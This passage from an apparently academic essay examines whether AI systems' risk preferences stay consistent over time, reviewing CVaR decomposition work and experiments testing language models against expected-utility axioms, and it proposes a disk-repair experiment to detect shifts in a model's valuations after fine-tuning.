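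Later work gets around the limit by giving the system a memory. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total of past rewards, which they call *stock*, to the description of the current situation. This is enough for the square-root objective. It also works for CVaR, if one chooses the initial stock correctly, because of the identity

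$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - R,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the worst share that counts. For a fixed target $b$, the system only has to minimize its expected shortfall below $b$, which is an ordinary expected utility. In the example, the best plan has a target of 4. If the system keeps this target after ruling out state 1, the safe action never falls short and the risky one falls short by 1 in state 2, so it keeps to the plan.

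The target still depends on the payoff in state 1. If that state had paid 12, the best target would have been 12, and the system would have taken the risky action. A system that follows its stock therefore behaves like the resolute agent. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that another popular way of splitting CVaR into stages cannot yield a single policy that is optimal for every level of risk.

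Another solution is to reapply the risk measure at each stage, as the step-by-step cautious agent did, but the resulting valuations depend on the order of learning. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) takes this approach and notes that such objectives keep the recursive structure, while others may lead to inconsistent policies. For systems that never stop learning, *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) proposes *local time consistency*, which need hold only over part of the system's history. Developers could require this consistency between rounds of retraining but not across them.

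A policy can be consistent even if the system's preferences are not. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) treats time consistency as a property of a policy and dynamic consistency as a property of preferences. Time consistency is easy to obtain. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes any policy that no other policy uniformly improves on and constructs later risk measures under which it remains optimal. Seeing a system carry out its plan is therefore weak evidence that its later valuations came from its earlier ones.

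### Experiments on language models

A training objective determines what training rewards, but the trained system may value something else. To find out what a language model values, one has to give it choices and observe what it does.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested independence on several families of models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). They asked each model to compare two lotteries, then to compare them again with the same third lottery mixed into both. One question offered a choice between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Models that write out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answer directly.

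But the test provides little evidence about Allais's objection. The models were instructed to maximize their monetary gain, so each question had a right answer, and a violation was a mistake rather than a preference. The cautious agent would pass the sample question, because more money is better with or without the mixture. Detecting such an agent requires a question that offers a choice between a safe option and a risky one, then changes whether the safe option guarantees a good result.

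When Tak and colleagues gave no such instruction, the reasoning models still tended to maximize expected winnings, which satisfies P2. But Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance to one with unknown odds. This preference alone doesn't violate P2, since the model might treat the unknown chance as lower than 50 percent. To test whether it is part of Ellsberg's pattern, one would also have to offer the opposite bet on the unknown odds.

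Other results are less direct. Expected utility implies that equally good gambles over three fixed prizes lie on parallel straight lines when plotted in a triangle. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in such a triangle and found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory, the leading psychological model of risky choice, matched the pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the most violations of the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite its name, this axiom concerns adding options to a menu, not adding shared outcomes to a pair of acts.

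Nobody seems to have tested the full theory of subjective expected utility on a language model. Andrews (2026) writes in *Revealed Rationality* that tests based on such models' choices "appear not to exist", and proposes one in which a model repeatedly divides a budget among securities that each pay out in a single state, at varying prices. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition under which some set of probabilities and some risk-averse utility function could explain all the choices. Their version for state-dependent utility is the closest match to the theorem of Berton and colleagues. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, ran a test of this kind on people and found that their choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known.

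*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely choices follow expected utility rather than testing for an exact fit. Helzner tried the method on the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. In two of the four combinations of model and task, the measure varied systematically with the randomness setting used to generate answers. Separating the models' beliefs from their utilities was much harder. Adding choices with known probabilities, which should in principle reveal utilities, narrowed the estimates by less than 1 percent.

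Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered 98 students a gamble with equal chances of winning 200 or losing 100, and then offered it again. According to *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017), 69 percent of those told they had won chose to play again. Most of those told they had lost also played again, but most who did not know the result declined. Psychologists call this pattern the *disjunction effect*. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether the effect violates the Sure-Thing Principle.

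There appears to be no published test of this pattern on a language model. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills) tested GPT-5 for disjunction fallacies, but these are errors in judging how likely "A or B" is and don't involve a choice under either answer.

#### Stated probabilities

There is more evidence on whether models' probabilities are coherent. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models ever rate "A and B" as more likely than A, and whether their probabilities move in the right direction as a quantity in the question increases. In English, the five models it lists rated "A and B" as more likely than A on 0 to 10 percent of items, but moved their probabilities in the wrong direction at rates of 28 to 33 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 never made the first error but made the second at a rate of 29 percent. A model can therefore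 follow a familiar rule of probability almost perfectly and still often adjust its probabilities in the wrong direction when the evidence changes.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes's rule when given evidence. This consistency may not last through a long conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the correlation between models' updates in games and the updates that Bayes's rule requires declined as the games went on. In early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal activity followed the rule much better than the models' stated beliefs did.

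*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If a model now gives an event a 60 percent probability, the probabilities it expects to give after the next observation should also average 60 percent. The paper cites earlier controlled experiments in which language models violated this condition.

Coherent probabilities matter here only if the model acts on them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained everything the model knew about the diagnosis, also knowing the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. In four medical settings, the decisions did add information, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The method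 lets utility depend on the state, so an unusual utility does not count as evidence of a dishonest report.

#### Changes through training

Andrews surveys several experiments that measure how training affects coherence. In one, reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's probabilities harder to exploit, although the training did not target this. In another, models learned to apply Bayes's rule better by imitating a Bayesian program. These experiments compare a model's coherence before and after training, but a model can become more coherent and still reverse its earlier preferences.

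Tak and colleagues produced such a change without any training. When they prompted Qwen3-4B to express fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the expected winnings, but its scores on the axioms fell only modestly. The neutral and fearful models each made fairly coherent choices, but the neutral model's plans would have poorly predicted the fearful model's choices. Testing each version of a retrained model separately for coherence could likewise miss a reversal between versions.

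### A direct test

A better experiment would compare a model's plans with its later choices. Suppose an assistant has to choose a repair tool for a user's damaged disk, which has one of three equally likely faults. Tool $f$ recovers 9 files under fault 1 and none under fault 2, while tool $g$ recovers 4 files under either of those faults. Under fault 3, the user gets back the same number of files with either tool, which is none in one version of the problem and 10 in another. Let $A$ be the event that the disk has fault 1 or 2.

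1. Ask the model to choose between $f$ and $g$ in both versions, before it knows the fault. Different answers violate P2.
2. State in the prompt that a scan has ruled out fault 3, and ask again in both versions.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on documents establishing that disks of this kind never have fault 3. The documents should not mention the tools or favor either of the other faults. Then ask the questions from the first step again.
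4. Count how often the later choice differs from the plan in the same version of the problem.

Each kind of agent discussed so far would leave a different pattern, apart from one ambiguity.

| Plan (0 / 10 files under fault 3) | Choice after learning $A$ (0 / 10) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ / $f$ | $f$ / $f$ | Obeys P2 here and keeps to its plan |
| $f$ / $g$ | $g$ / $g$ | Violates P2 and reverses, like the cautious agent |
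| $f$ / $g$ | $f$ / $g$ | Violates P2 but is resolute |
| $g$ / $g$ | $g$ / $g$ | Obeys P2 here, or plans step by step |
| $f$ / $f$ | $g$ / $g$ | Obeys P2 here, but its valuations changed |

Repeating the test with an event when the model does not expect to learn whether it occurred removes the ambiguity in the fourth row, because an agent that plans step by step can violate P2 in that case. The pattern in the last row is the important one for retraining. If that pattern appears after fine-tuning but not when the prompt supplies the same fact, the training did more than teach the model that fact.

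Random variation would produce some reversals by itself. A model that picks $f$ 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers in 32 percent of pairs. These reversals are equally common in both directions, at 16 percent each, so a systematic change would appear as a difference between the two directions. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) illustrates the danger of mistaking random variation for a systematic pattern. In a set of experiments that it reexamines, one of Allais's patterns was no more common than its mirror image under a stricter test, and it concludes that studies of the pattern mostly do not rule out expected utility.

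The order of the options also needs to vary. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Gemma 4 scored zero on a check that offered it two identical portfolios, because it chose by position. Giving the model the same role throughout helps, as Andrews recommends, because answers given in different roles may not belong to one agent. Answers from separate conversations may not either, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests probabilities both across independent chats and within a single one. The repair problem could use the same two settings.

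Money would be a poor outcome to use, because many models already have a formula for valuing it. A model that averages the number of recovered files will also pass, so the test should include outcomes that are harder to add up, such as losing family photographs or tax records. Questions with known probabilities can serve as a check. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes a general method for constructing Allais choices and reports using it with people.

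Fine-tuning needs two further controls. A copy of the model trained on unrelated documents of the same length would show how much its choices drift under any training. The experimenters should also ask the model for the probability of each fault before and after training. If its probability for fault 2 has risen relative to that for fault 1, a switch to $g$ may be a reasonable response to the training documents. A small remaining probability for fault 3 matters less, because an agent that maximizes expected utility would still rank the two tools the same way.

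Adding a fourth fault to the same setup can test whether updates combine properly. One copy of the model would learn first that fault 4 is impossible and then that fault 3 is impossible. A second copy would learn these facts in the opposite order, and a third would learn both in one round. If the three copies choose different tools, they cannot all be conditional versions of the model they started from, even if each is coherent on its own.
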